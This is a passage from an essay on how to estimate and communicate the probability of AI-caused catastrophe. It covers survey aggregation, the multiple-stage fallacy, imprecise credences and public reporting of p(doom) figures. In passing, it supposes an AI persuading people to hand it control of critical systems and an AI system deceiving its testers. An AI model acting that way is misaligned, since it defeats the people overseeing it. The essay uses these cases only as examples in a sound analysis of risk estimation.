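This is why precise Bayesians say that a distribution over probabilities can be reduced to one number. They think a rational person's beliefs are exact probabilities that she revises as evidence comes in. For a single bet, only the weighted average matters. The spread affects how much that average changes with new evidence, as with the bent coin. After one breakage, for example, your estimate for the repaired machine should jump to 19.9%.

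An imprecise credence can't be averaged into a single number this way, because its probabilities have no weights. If you are prepared to say only that the chance is 0.1% or 20%, giving the two values equal weight adds the claim that neither is more likely than the other. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who would bet on an event at odds that imply a 1% chance, would bet against it at odds that imply 10%, and would take neither side in between. The arithmetic mean of her range is 5.5%, but she could object that this is no more her view than 2% or 9% is.

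### Bates's 1.6%

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Bates argued that forecasters had overstated the risk because they neglected the spread around their estimates. He wrote the essay for a 2022 contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the chance of catastrophe, given AGI, at 15%. Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI risk estimated the probability of each of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming that somebody invents AGI. The average answers for the steps ranged from 57% to 97%, and their product was 18.7%.

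Bates then borrowed a method from a 2018 paper on why humans have seen no sign of alien civilizations. For each step, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random, so the six answers could come from six different people. It multiplied the six answers together and repeated the process 5,000 times. Just over half of the products were below 3%. Bates summarized them with a geometric mean of odds, which gave 1.6%. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

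All these low values arise because, in multiplication, no high answer can make up for a very low one. Six answers of 60% give a product of 4.7%. If one of the six drops to 10%, the product falls to 0.8%, but if it rises to 100%, the product reaches only 7.8%. Bates concluded that "means are misleading" for this sort of problem and that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

Readers of the essay objected to the choice of mean. About 5% of the simulated products were 50% or higher. If each product represents a way the world might be, those cases alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, so it cannot be 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of the same products, which is the figure to bet on by the reasoning about the machines, was about 9.6%.

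The geometric mean of odds is easier to defend for pooling the forecasts of several people who have each considered all the evidence. On resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, it has been slightly more accurate than the arithmetic mean. But it is very sensitive to extreme answers. In the example with two views, changing 0.1% to one in a billion leaves the arithmetic mean at about 10% but cuts the geometric mean a thousandfold, to 0.0014%. Superforecasters' answers about extinction by AI have differed by a factor of 100 billion, so a method this sensitive to the lowest answers is a poor choice here.

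Mixing answers from different people also lowers the result. Suppose one respondent says 20% at each of six steps and another says 95%. Their answers multiply to 0.006% and 74%, which average 37%. If a computer instead picks each step's answer at random from the two respondents, the average product is only 3.6%, because most mixtures contain several answers of 20%. Picking at random assumes that being right about one step has no bearing on being right about the next, which is hard to believe when one person's answers are consistently much lower than the other's.

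Bates's respondents were less extreme, but keeping each person's answers together still made a large difference. The same 42 people's answers produced all of these figures:

| Method | Probability of catastrophe, given AGI |
|---|---|
| Mix answers at random, multiply, take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Mix answers at random, multiply, take the arithmetic mean | 9.6% |
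| Multiply each person's own answers, take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Average the answers to each step, then multiply the averages | 18.7% |
| Ask for the overall probability directly and average the answers | 23.2% |

Bates cared less about the 1.6% than about the claim that we more likely than not live in a world with a risk below 3%. The meaning of that claim depends on which facts define a "world". Suppose you are 10% confident that the card in a sealed envelope is red. The card's color is already fixed, so you could say there is a 90% chance that you live in a world where the risk of red is zero, even though you are still 10% confident that it is red. Similarly, sorting possible futures by how hard alignment is could give a different distribution of risk than sorting them by which company first builds superintelligence. When the distribution comes from randomly mixing survey answers,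 it is unclear which facts define a world.

A distribution is more useful when it points to something people can investigate. Bates recommended spending much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, for example by studying how likely alignment is to be easy, and that advice holds whichever mean is right.

### Whether long chains push estimates down

An older objection is that splitting an event into many steps makes it look less likely than it is. Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 described "six stages of doom" for Donald Trump's campaign and gave him a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Six stages with a 52% chance of success at each multiply to about 2%, and 52% looks like a cautious estimate for any one of them. Trump won the nomination, and although one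 result can't prove that 2% was wrong, it is a good reason to examine the method.

Forecasters can go wrong by forgetting that each estimate has to assume success at all the earlier stages. In a passage quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky suspects that Silver applied his original view of Trump to the later stages, when he should have pictured a candidate who had already done better than expected several times. Likewise, estimating Carlsmith's fifth step means imagining that AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage despite strong incentives to prevent it. In that world, people's ability to control AI is probably worse than it seems today.

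Forecasters may also be reluctant to give high probabilities. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* takes an example from later in the same campaign, when prediction markets put Trump's chances of winning the nomination at 75%. To reach that figure by multiplying steps, a forecaster would have had to give him about an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Someone who has read about overconfidence may hesitate to say 90%. But a person who never goes above 90% for any step can't give a ten-step event more than a 35% chance, even if every step is practically certain.

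Carlsmith discussed these problems in his report and argued that a forecaster who skips the steps can make the opposite mistake, overlooking how many things have to be true. Some events do need many conditions, and a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He doubted that this proved much, since he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also accepted that a catastrophe could happen without all of his premises being true, which makes the product a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

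The direction of the bias depends on which outcome the forecaster divides into steps. If humanity's *survival* requires six things to go right, and each has an 80% chance, the same multiplication gives a 26% chance of survival and a 74% chance of catastrophe. Some of Carlsmith's reviewers thought this was the better way to set up the problem. A reader wary of long chains therefore has reason to ask why the author made one outcome, rather than the other, depend on a series of conditions.

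Some evidence suggests that multiplied estimates come out lower than direct ones. Bates's respondents gave 23.2% directly and 18.7% by steps, and the gap was wider among the 14 who considered themselves experts, at 39.1% and 29.6%. In 2023, superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's argument. They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three of its six steps and much more optimistic about the rest. Their median estimates for the steps were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%, but their median for all six together was 1%. Part of that fivefold gap may come from multiplying medians. We can't tell from the gaps alone which figure to trust, because people may estimate the steps too low, or they may not think of the steps when asked for the total.

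### Uncertain inputs in recent risk models

Engineers multiplied the probabilities of successive failures long before anyone did so for AI. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace the practice to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. Reactor analysts could identify most of the ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings, and nobody has a complete list of its possible failures. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues conclude that work on catastrophic AI risk is still mostly qualitative. Researchers usually convey their uncertainty by discussing it or describing several scenarios, and rarely put probabilities on it.

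Other fields have methods for handling uncertain inputs. In one approach to cybersecurity, analysts give distributions for how often attacks happen, how vulnerable the target is and how much a successful attack costs. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws a value from each distribution and combines them, which produces a distribution of losses. Carlsmith tried something similar for his premises. It somewhat narrowed his range of 1% to 40%, but he warned that it missed some of the correlations between steps. Bates's simulation has the same weakness.

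Bayesian networks represent correlations explicitly, as diagrams of linked factors in which each factor's probability depends on the factors that influence it. An analyst can make the later stages of a cyberattack depend on the earlier ones, and can revise the whole estimate when new test results arrive. But the analyst needs more numbers. Carlsmith's chain follows a single path and needs six probabilities, while a network of six yes-or-no factors can need up to 63 if every factor is linked to every other. Jackson and colleagues say that well-calibrated figures of this kind are hard to get from experts. They also describe a framework in which assessors place each risk in a band and record their assumptions and uncertainty, instead of giving an exact probability.

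Economists sometimes leave the probability open and look for conclusions that hold across many values. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, call the probabilities of different AI futures highly uncertain. They calculate what a planner acting for all of humanity would pay to reduce the risk of extinction, and find that for a wide variety of inputs the amount is large even when the risk is low. The planner's decision on whether to develop the technology at all depends more on the assumptions. If there is no limit to how much people can benefit from growing wealth, the expected gains can outweigh the risk of extinction.

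Trying many inputs protects a conclusion against errors in those inputs, but the model itself may be wrong. Sampling different values for Carlsmith's six probabilities would not reveal a route to catastrophe that bypasses his premises, or a safeguard he hadn't thought of.

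## The argument that thin evidence warrants a range of credences

A precise Bayesian who worries that her model of AI risk leaves something out can give that possibility a probability as well, and average over it. Some philosophers reply that she has no better evidence for the new number than for the ones she is trying to correct. They think she should have an imprecise credence instead, and James Joyce, a philosopher, gave an influential argument for this view in papers published in 2005 and 2010. Applied to AI, it goes roughly like this:

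1. Your credences should reflect your evidence and not go beyond it.
2. The evidence about AI catastrophe does not favour any exact probability over its close neighbours, such as 10% over 9% or 11%.
3. Therefore, an exact credence in AI catastrophe goes beyond your evidence.
4. The set of all probabilities compatible with your evidence does not go beyond it.
5. Therefore, your credence should be that set.

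Much of the dispute is about whether a range of credences goes beyond the evidence. If it does, someone could accept that every exact credence has the same fault and still reject the range.

Joyce was developing an idea from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1921 that new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but either way gives us "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". Keynes called this the weight of an argument. Peden (2018) keeps that name because lawyers typically use "weight of evidence" to mean which side the evidence favours. Joyce thought that exact credences struggle to represent weight, since they give the tested coin and the bent coin the same 0.5, whereas sets of probabilities can represent the difference.

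Precise Bayesians answer that resilience already captures the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), that answer cannot explain why it might be reasonable to prefer a bet on the tested coin. But the width of a range does not reliably measure the weight of evidence either. If one witness says a coin favours heads and an equally reliable witness says it favours tails, you have more evidence than before but no reason to narrow your range.

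Joyce also had a more direct complaint. As Vallinder (2018), in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, presents it, someone who forms an exact credence on very little evidence is acting as if she had information that she lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example from Elga, in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. A stranger walks up to you and takes three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next object is toothpaste? It would be strange to answer 38% and insist that 35% is wrong. (Elga himself thinks that rational credences are exact, because of how people with ranges would handle a series of bets.)

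### No past cases and no theory

To apply the bag argument to AI, we need a reason to think the evidence about AI catastrophe is similarly unspecific. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, provide one by considering the ways a forecaster could justify a probability estimate to a sceptic.

One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction from AI has no such class. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

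They accept that this is a matter of degree. Even the insurer has to decide which drivers are similar enough, though her estimate might vary by only about 20% depending on the data she picks. Political events are harder to classify. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the eurozone could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Extinction by AI is further from past experience than any of the events on Tetlock's scale.

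A forecaster with a reliable theory can sometimes do without past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts. They can use these to work out how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, and extend the relationship to impacts larger than any they have seen. They then use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to calculate how much energy would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Combining the two results gives the probability of a catastrophic impact.

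Narayanan and Kapoor think this works only because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event. With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and how people govern it, and nobody has equations for those. Some forecasters assume that AGI would need about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much shakier than the ones about asteroids, and it concerns when AGI might arrive rather than whether people would lose control of it.

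Without cases or a theory, forecasters have only their judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates guesses. They point out that the written reasons given by participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament contained very little quantitative modelling of what happens once powerful AI exists. One forecaster might imagine an AI that persuades people to give it control of critical systems, and another might imagine one that looks for resources in space and leaves people alone. Both scenarios are reasonable to consider, but it's hard to see how either leads to an estimate of 3% rather than 6%.

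The contrast with asteroids is somewhat overstated, because the probability of an impact is only part of the risk. As titotal notes, people might be able to deflect the asteroid, and there is no reliable empirical way to estimate their chance of success. But a reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that scientists can calculate the asteroid risk without considering people's reactions, whereas there would be no AI risk to calculate without human activity.

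Many past cases don't always help, either. titotal takes a dataset of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which attacks become steadily less frequent as the death toll rises. Extending the trend line to the whole human race gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this figure seriously, because the data cover death tolls across about three orders of magnitude and the line has to hold for another seven. If it bends down even slightly, the true figure could be a thousand times lower.

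All this makes it very plausible that the evidence on AI does not single out an exact probability. The same is true of almost every other subject. An astronomer cannot distinguish a one-in-a-million chance of an impact from a chance 1% higher, and an insurer whose estimates vary by 20% cannot tell 5.0% from 5.1%. If Joyce's argument rules out an exact credence in AI catastrophe, it also rules out exact credences about nearly everything except coins, dice and lotteries. AI differs from other subjects in how many values the evidence leaves open.

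### Probabilities for events that happen once

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose using today's forecasts of AI catastrophe to justify public policy, but they don't claim that the lack of a reference class makes a probability meaningless. They describe their case as empirical and allow that AI forecasts could one day have better support. They have no objection in principle to giving probabilities for unique events, and on that point they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, who has defended such probabilities.

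titotal summarizes a related argument of Alexander's by asking for the population of Tanzania. Most readers will want to say that they don't know. But they do know that it is more than ten people and less than a trillion, and with a little thought they can narrow it down a lot further. By giving an estimate, they bring this knowledge into the discussion, and a decision based on a rough number may well be better than one made without any. Much the same is true of events that happen at most once. There is no useful record of presidents slipping on banana peels, but you can be extremely confident that Vladimir Putin will not die that way next year.

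Alexander's argument works well against someone who says that we know nothing about the probability of AI catastrophe and should therefore keep quiet. It works less well against Joyce, because a range also conveys what a person knows. "More than ten and less than a trillion" is a range, and so is a belief that the chance of AI catastrophe is between 1% and 50%. titotal adds that a guess about Tanzania cannot be wrong by more than about five orders of magnitude, because everyone has a rough idea of how large and small countries can be. The probability of an unlikely event has no comparable floor.

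Forecasters have another reply to the worry about reference classes. They already estimate the probability of other events with hardly any precedents, such as a war in which one side uses nuclear weapons. People who refuse to give numbers still make the same kind of judgment in words. Someone who calls a risk negligible has in effect placed it below some threshold, and other people may have very different thresholds in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They are comparing two probabilities of an unprecedented event, so it seems fair to ask them roughly how large the difference is.

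I think this reply is right about vague words, and a stated number also lets us see how much someone changes her mind in response to news. But these benefits of stating a number aren't evidence that 10% is more accurate than 9%, so they don't undermine Joyce's premise.

### Adding one ball

Another way to test whether you have an exact credence is to compare AI catastrophe with an event whose probability you know. If an urn holds 1,000 balls and 100 are red, which is more likely, that you draw a red ball or that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100?

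Suppose you can't say which is more likely. If your credence in the catastrophe were exactly 10%, you should judge the two equally likely. Adding one red ball would raise the chance of drawing red to 101 in 1,001, or about 10.09%, and you should then consider the draw more likely. But most people who couldn't answer with 100 red balls still couldn't with 101, and perhaps not with 150 either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same test for preferences. If you are exactly indifferent between two jobs, a slightly higher salary for one of them should settle the matter, but if you are undecided, it often won't. Being unable to compare two things is therefore different from judging them equal. If the urn holds one red ball, you might be sure that the catastrophe is more likely than drawing red, and if it holds 600, you might be sure that drawing red is more likely. On the imprecise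 view, your range covers the proportions in between, for which you have no answer.

But you can fail this kind of test even when there is an exact quantity to find. If you hold a parcel in each hand, you may be unable to tell which is heavier, and adding a coin to one of them may not change that. Both parcels still have exact weights. Your credence might likewise be exact but hard for you to detect. The philosopher Isaac Levi insisted on distinguishing a belief that someone cannot measure well from one that is indeterminate in itself, and we can't tell from the urn example which kind we have.

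Miriam Schoenfield, another philosopher, has argued that evidence always supports an exact credence, but that people with limited powers of reasoning need not have one. If she is right, the imprecision comes from our limits and not from the evidence. In the case of AI, some of it surely does. Carlsmith's own estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood, and the evidence can't have changed that often. The urn test is good evidence that most people lack an exact credence in AI catastrophe, but it doesn't settle whether a perfect reasoner with the same evidence would also lack one.

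### Dividing up the possibilities

A perfect reasoner who has no reason to favour any possibility over another might try to reach an exact probability by treating them all as equally likely. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference. The probability she gets depends on how she divides the possibilities.

Vallinder discusses an urn of a hundred marbles whose colours you don't know. If the options are "black" and "not black", the principle of indifference gives a probability of 1/2 that a marble drawn at random is black. If the options are the eleven basic colour words of English, it gives 1/11. With AI, the options "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" give a 50% probability of catastrophe. If you split "no catastrophe" into a ban on advanced AI, a technical dead end, modest benefits and enormous wealth, the probability of catastrophe falls to 20%, although you have learned nothing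 about AI.

Quantities on a continuous scale have the same problem. Suppose you know only that AI will match the best human researchers in somewhere between one and ten years. If you treat all times in that range as equally likely, the chance that it happens within two years is one in nine, or 11%. But you could also think in terms of speed, meaning the average share of today's gap that developers close each year. This lies between 0.1 and 1, and taking two years or less means a speed of at least 0.5. If you treat all speeds as equally likely, the chance is 0.5/0.9, or 56%. Time and speed describe the same fact, but no single probability distribution can be uniform over both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a real example from climate science, where researchers can describe the ice in clouds either by how long it stays up or by how fast it falls.

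Someone with an imprecise credence can avoid the choice by including both distributions in her set, among many others. A precise Bayesian can also avoid it, by giving up the principle of indifference and using her judgment to pick a starting point. (Laplace's rule for the bent coin depends on such a choice too.) Joyce thought that even a perfect rule for dividing up possibilities would not solve the problem, because it would still give an exact number where the evidence is too thin to support one.

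Exact probabilities for two events can also leave the probability of both uncertain. Suppose you have good grounds for a 70% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2040 and a 60% chance that nobody has solved alignment by then, but no evidence on how the two are related. The chance that both happen is at least 30%, because the two probabilities add up to 130%, and at most 60%, the smaller of the two. Multiplying them gives 42%, but that assumes the events are independent. Carlsmith's conditional estimates avoid that assumption, but they require a judgment about how the events are related, for which evidence may be missing.

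### Arbitrary points and arbitrary endpoints

Suppose the evidence permits any credence in AI catastrophe from 1% to 50%, and Anna's is 10%. She agrees that 9% or 20% would have been just as reasonable. It isn't obvious that she has done anything wrong. A shopper who takes one of twenty identical tins of soup has no reason to prefer that tin, and nobody calls her irrational. The philosopher William James held that people are free to believe what they like as long as it is consistent with their evidence.

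Vallinder points out that the argument for imprecision requires more than the claim that no exact credence is best. A precise Bayesian can accept that claim and still say the evidence permits many exact credences. Joyce has to show that each of them is an unjustified response to the evidence.

That claim has some merit. The shopper's choice makes no difference to her dinner, whereas people who put the probability at 2% and 40% might live very differently. By choosing 10%, Anna also commits herself to a huge number of comparisons. She has to think that AI catastrophe is more likely than drawing a red ball from a thousand balls if 99 are red, but less likely than drawing one if 101 are red, and she can't explain why.

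Exact credences also leave no room for suspending judgment. Anna's 10% for catastrophe and 90% against add up to 100%, as a precise Bayesian's credences always do, so nothing is left uncommitted. If her credence were the range from 1% to 50%, she would give catastrophe at least 1% and its absence at least 50%, leaving 49% uncommitted. Some philosophers use this remainder to measure how little the evidence bears on a question.

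But a range has two exact endpoints, so by moving from a point to a range, Anna seems to replace one unsupported number with two. The evidence about AI does not favour 1% over 0.8% as the lower limit, or 50% over 47% as the upper limit, any more than it favours 10% as a credence.

Her mistake must be that her estimate is too precise for the evidence, not that it is a single number. As Vallinder observes, a range from 9.99% to 10.01% would be just as hard to justify as 10%. Nobody has a general account of how much precision is too much.

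A defender of ranges might say that the limits of a range are vague. We can be sure that some people are tall without knowing the exact height at which tallness begins, and we can be sure that a credence of 10.000% is too exact without knowing where the proper range ends. Or she might say, as the statistician Peter Walley did of most such models, that a range describes someone's beliefs only partially. Both answers seem sensible, but Anna can use them too. She can say that her "10%" means "about 10%", and that the extra decimal places are part of the mathematics rather than her belief.

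The remaining complaint is a matter of degree. Anna's 10% excludes every other value, while a range from 1% to 50% excludes only the values outside it, so she goes further beyond the evidence. Vallinder suggests that an imprecise Bayesian could settle for this and say that people may differ, partly as a matter of taste, in how far they are willing to go beyond limited evidence. On that view, the evidence about AI would permit a range but not require one.

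### White's coin

The philosopher Roger White objects that people with imprecise credences respond bizarrely to evidence. In a version of his case, a friend has looked up whether a certain Siberian river is more than 900 kilometres long. You have no idea, and your credence is the range from 10% to 90%. She takes a fair coin and writes the true answer ("longer" or "not longer") on the heads side and the false answer on the tails side. She paints over the original markings, so you can see the words but can't tell which side is heads. Then she tosses the coin.

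Before you look, your credence that the coin landed heads should be exactly 50%. You look, and the word "longer" is facing up. That word is on the heads side if the river is longer than 900 kilometres and on the tails side if it isn't, so the coin landed heads if and only if the river is that long. Your credence in heads now has to match your credence that the river is that long, which runs from 10% to 90%.

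If the coin had shown "not longer", it would have landed heads only if the river is *not* longer than 900 kilometres, and your credence in that also runs from 10% to 90%. Whichever word comes up, a sharp credence about a fair coin spreads into a wide range. Philosophers call this *dilation*. You know before the toss that it will happen. Under a widely discussed rule called the Reflection Principle, your present credence should match the credence you expect to have later, so it seems you should have had the wide range from the start, which would be absurd for a coin you know to be fair.

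This can leave you worse off. Imagine a bet that pays $12 if the coin landed heads and costs you $10 if it landed tails. Before looking, you should expect to gain $1. After looking, your expected result ranges from a loss of $7.80 to a gain of $9.80. If you accept only bets that are favourable across your whole range of credences, you will turn this one down whatever you see, so you would do better not to look. Free information never has this effect on a Bayesian with precise credences.

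In reply, Joyce's defenders point out that the word on the coin is relevant. Someone with an exact credence of 70% that the river is longer should move to 70% for heads if she sees "longer" and to 30% if she sees "not longer". Only a person at exactly 50% can ignore what she sees. An imprecise credence is like a committee whose members each have an exact one. If the word is "longer", a member at 10% about the river moves to 10% for heads, and a member at 90% moves to 90%. If it is "not longer", their positions are reversed. Each member's two possible results average 50%, as the Reflection Principle requires. The range is the same after either word, but the committee is in a different state because its members have swapped places.

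In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey argues that this answer is inadequate because Joyce's account can lead to inconsistent beliefs when combined with the Reflection Principle. Defenders of the account would then have to find a compelling reason to reject the principle, or accept that the rational credences in White's case are exact.

White's case seems too contrived to settle whether anyone should have a range for AI catastrophe. But it is a problem for the idea that a wider range means less evidence, because you know strictly more after seeing the coin, yet your credence in heads has widened from a single number to a range of 80 percentage points.

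### Updating a range

Most evidence about AI is more straightforward than the painted coin example. Suppose someone's credence in AI catastrophe is the range from 1% to 50%, and researchers discover something that is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. She updates each probability in her range separately by Bayes' rule, which is easiest to do by converting each one to odds, multiplying by five and converting back.

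| | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Credence before | 1% | 50% |
| Odds before | 1 to 99 | 1 to 1 |
| Odds after multiplying by five | 5 to 99 | 5 to 1 |
| Credence after | 4.8% | 83.3% |

Her range has moved up, as it should, but it has also widened from 49 percentage points to more than 78. Reassuring evidence of the same strength would have narrowed it, to between about 0.2% and 16.7%. These changes in width come from measuring in percentages. The upper odds are still 99 times the lower odds, as they were before the discovery. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, the range went from between −4.60 and 0 to between −2.99 and 1.61, so its width was 4.60 both times. Evidence of this kind shifts the whole range in log-odds without narrowing it.

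She can still learn a great deal from strong evidence, so her wide range doesn't justify ignoring it. Three independent discoveries of the same strength would multiply the odds by 125 and move her range to between 56% and 99%. After ten, even the lower end would be above 99.99%, and the difference between the two ends would hardly matter.

The calculation assumes that everyone in the imaginary committee agrees about what the discovery means, which is optimistic for AI. If an AI system deceives its testers, some people will see a sign of disaster, and others will be relieved that the testers caught it. Suppose some members think the event is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming than if one is not, and others think it is only half as likely. If the set combines each of these views with each of the earlier probabilities, the new range runs from 0.5% to 83%, which is wider in log-odds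 too.

Someone whose range for AI catastrophe runs from 0 to 1 is much worse off, because the discovery leaves that range unchanged. A probability of 0 stays at 0, a probability of 1 stays at 1, and the values in between still fill the whole interval. Leaving out the two endpoints doesn't help. After the discovery, the range will still include 1%, because a starting probability of 0.2% will have risen to that level. If the evidence were a million times as likely given a catastrophe as without one, the range would still include 1%, updated from a starting probability of about one in a hundred million. However strong the evidence is, some starting probability is low enough to offset it. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*.

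Joyce knew about the problem and accepted it for a coin of completely unknown bias. In his words, "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance", because you have no settled view of how data should change your mind. Yet if you tossed such a coin 1,000 times and got 500 heads, you would surely be justified in thinking it was close to fair.

Vallinder proves that excluding extreme values at the start isn't enough to solve the problem for the coin. If the set contains every way of reaching a starting probability between, say, 10% and 90%, its range will still include all of those values after any number of tosses, because some members will have barely changed. For example, one member might start at 20%, with that value weighted as if it came from a million earlier tosses. After 500 heads in 1,000 new tosses, it would rise only to 20.03%.

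Learning is possible only if you limit how much weight each member's starting opinion gets. Suppose each opinion counts for ten imaginary tosses, and the members cover every possible split between heads and tails. After 500 heads in 1,000 real tosses, the range is 49.5% to 50.5%. If each opinion counts for 1,000 imaginary tosses instead, the range is 25% to 75%. The real tosses are the same in both cases, so the evidence doesn't determine which limit to choose.

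Vallinder thinks this exposes a general flaw in Joyce's position. Before you have any evidence, you can rule out almost no probabilities. If your credence must include every probability compatible with your evidence, you have to start with the full range from 0 to 1 for any claim that logic doesn't settle, and belief inertia will keep you there. This would apply to even the most ordinary beliefs. Vallinder has a friend who sometimes eats phaal, an extremely hot curry. The chance that he will eat it tonight is surely between 0.1% and 90%, but someone who strictly followed the rule could never say so.

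For AI, the same rule would give a range from 0% to 100%, and no experiment or accident short of the catastrophe itself would narrow it. A person who says "1% to 50%" must have relied on more than her evidence to exclude the other values, which is the argument's objection to the precise Bayesian.

There are several ways to repair the view. Walley regarded the full range as a trivial model of complete ignorance and noted that slightly narrower ranges can lead to reasonable conclusions. Susanna Rinard, a philosopher, argues that the full range is never a legitimate state of belief. Others would drop any committee member who gave a very low probability to something that then happened. This allows learning, but it requires an arbitrary cut-off, its result can depend on the order of the evidence, and it would sometimes leave no members. According to *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability*,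 people who want beliefs to reflect only the evidence must either remain unable to learn or apparently go beyond the evidence.

An imprecise Bayesian can also reply that everyone needs some standards for interpreting evidence, and that these can't come from evidence. Precise Bayesians rely on such standards too when they reject absurdly stubborn starting points. This is a fair defence of having a range, but it requires giving up the premise that credences must not go beyond the evidence. Without that premise, the argument no longer shows that Anna has to abandon her 10%.

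Vallinder is more hopeful about giving each probability in the set a weight that grows or shrinks with the evidence. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, you could be much more confident in values near 50% than in values near 90%, even if you hadn't ruled out the higher ones. Similarly, a forecaster could keep a range from 1% to 50% for AI catastrophe while saying which parts of it the evidence supports best. But the weights would have to differ from ordinary probabilities in some way, or the forecaster could use them to average the range into a single number.

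## What a listener infers from a stated percentage

Even if Anna's 10% is a reasonable credence, announcing it may mislead people, because they may assume she calculated it from data. After Hubinger's post in September 2026, several critics made this complaint without disputing that he believed what he wrote.

Six days after the post, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that stating a probability implies both expertise and evidence. He wrote that most non-technical people, including journalists, hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science and take it for an expert estimate. But no field has a track record of predicting extinction by AI, whereas epidemiologists in the COVID pandemic had earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biology to draw on. On evidence, Gold wrote that figures like Hubinger's come mostly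 from starting assumptions and judgment. He accepts that such credences help people compare and update their beliefs, and he doesn't object to warnings about AI, only to putting made-up numbers in them.

Gold also points out that Hubinger only graduated from college in 2019. This is a weak objection, since Hinton has been in the field for decades and gives a similar figure with no better method. Gold also overstates his case when he writes that the number has "no evidence behind it". He thinks AI obviously poses serious risks, and presumably has some evidence for that. His complaint is stronger if he means that the evidence is not the kind people expect behind a percentage.

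Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Rain forecasts are based on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash are based on a century of safety data. She argues that p(doom) relies on the speaker's reputation instead of data, and that the percentage makes the claim sound scientific.

Some news coverage supports these critics. Axios reported that leading researchers "debate and calculate" the risk of extinction, although Hubinger had shown no calculation. Scribner wrote that researchers had "acknowledged" a non-zero chance of it, as if they were admitting an established fact. Shendruk notes that in 2023 *The New York Times* called p(doom) a "morbid new statistic". Three examples don't show what the public believes, but many people first see these figures in such articles. Articles can also lose details,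 as when Shendruk herself restates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030", about six years too early.

### Reporting one's own uncertainty

People who use these numbers usually reply that they are only expressing their own uncertainty. On this view, "There is a 20% chance that AI kills us all" describes a state of mind, as "I'm quite worried" does, and it is a mistake to read a scientific model into it. Hubinger even signaled this by writing "I personally think".

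In their 2022 research review, *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, Dhami and Mandel note that people tend to express inner uncertainty in the first person ("I am 10% certain") and uncertainty about the world in the third ("there is a 10% chance"). Hubinger's "I personally think it is >10%" combines the two. Fox LA's headline attributed the claim to an Anthropic researcher but left out "I personally think", presenting the 10% as something that AI "has".

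In *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, Dean Valentine (2026) disputes the standard reply that a stated probability only reports the speaker's uncertainty. Among people who trade estimates of AI risk, "20%" roughly means unlikely but far from impossible. Everyone else mostly sees percentages in rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls, which come from well-understood procedures. When an AI researcher gives a percentage for an event in their own field, listeners assume it came from a similar procedure and change their minds accordingly.

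A listener's assumption about how an estimate was produced can make a large difference to what she infers from it. Suppose she starts at 1% and hears a researcher truthfully report a credence of 10%. If she thinks the figure comes from a tested method, she might give it nine times as much weight as her own view, which would move her to 9.1%. If she thinks it is a hunch, she might give it a quarter as much weight as her own view and move only to 2.8%.

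Valentine also imagines a financial adviser who tells you that your portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust, and later admits to having guessed. You would probably be angry, even if 0.05% had been the adviser's honest credence. You might be angry partly because the adviser could have calculated the risk and didn't bother. AI researchers can't be faulted for this, since they have no accepted calculation to run. But you would also have a right to feel misled about where the figure came from, and that complaint applies to AI researchers too.

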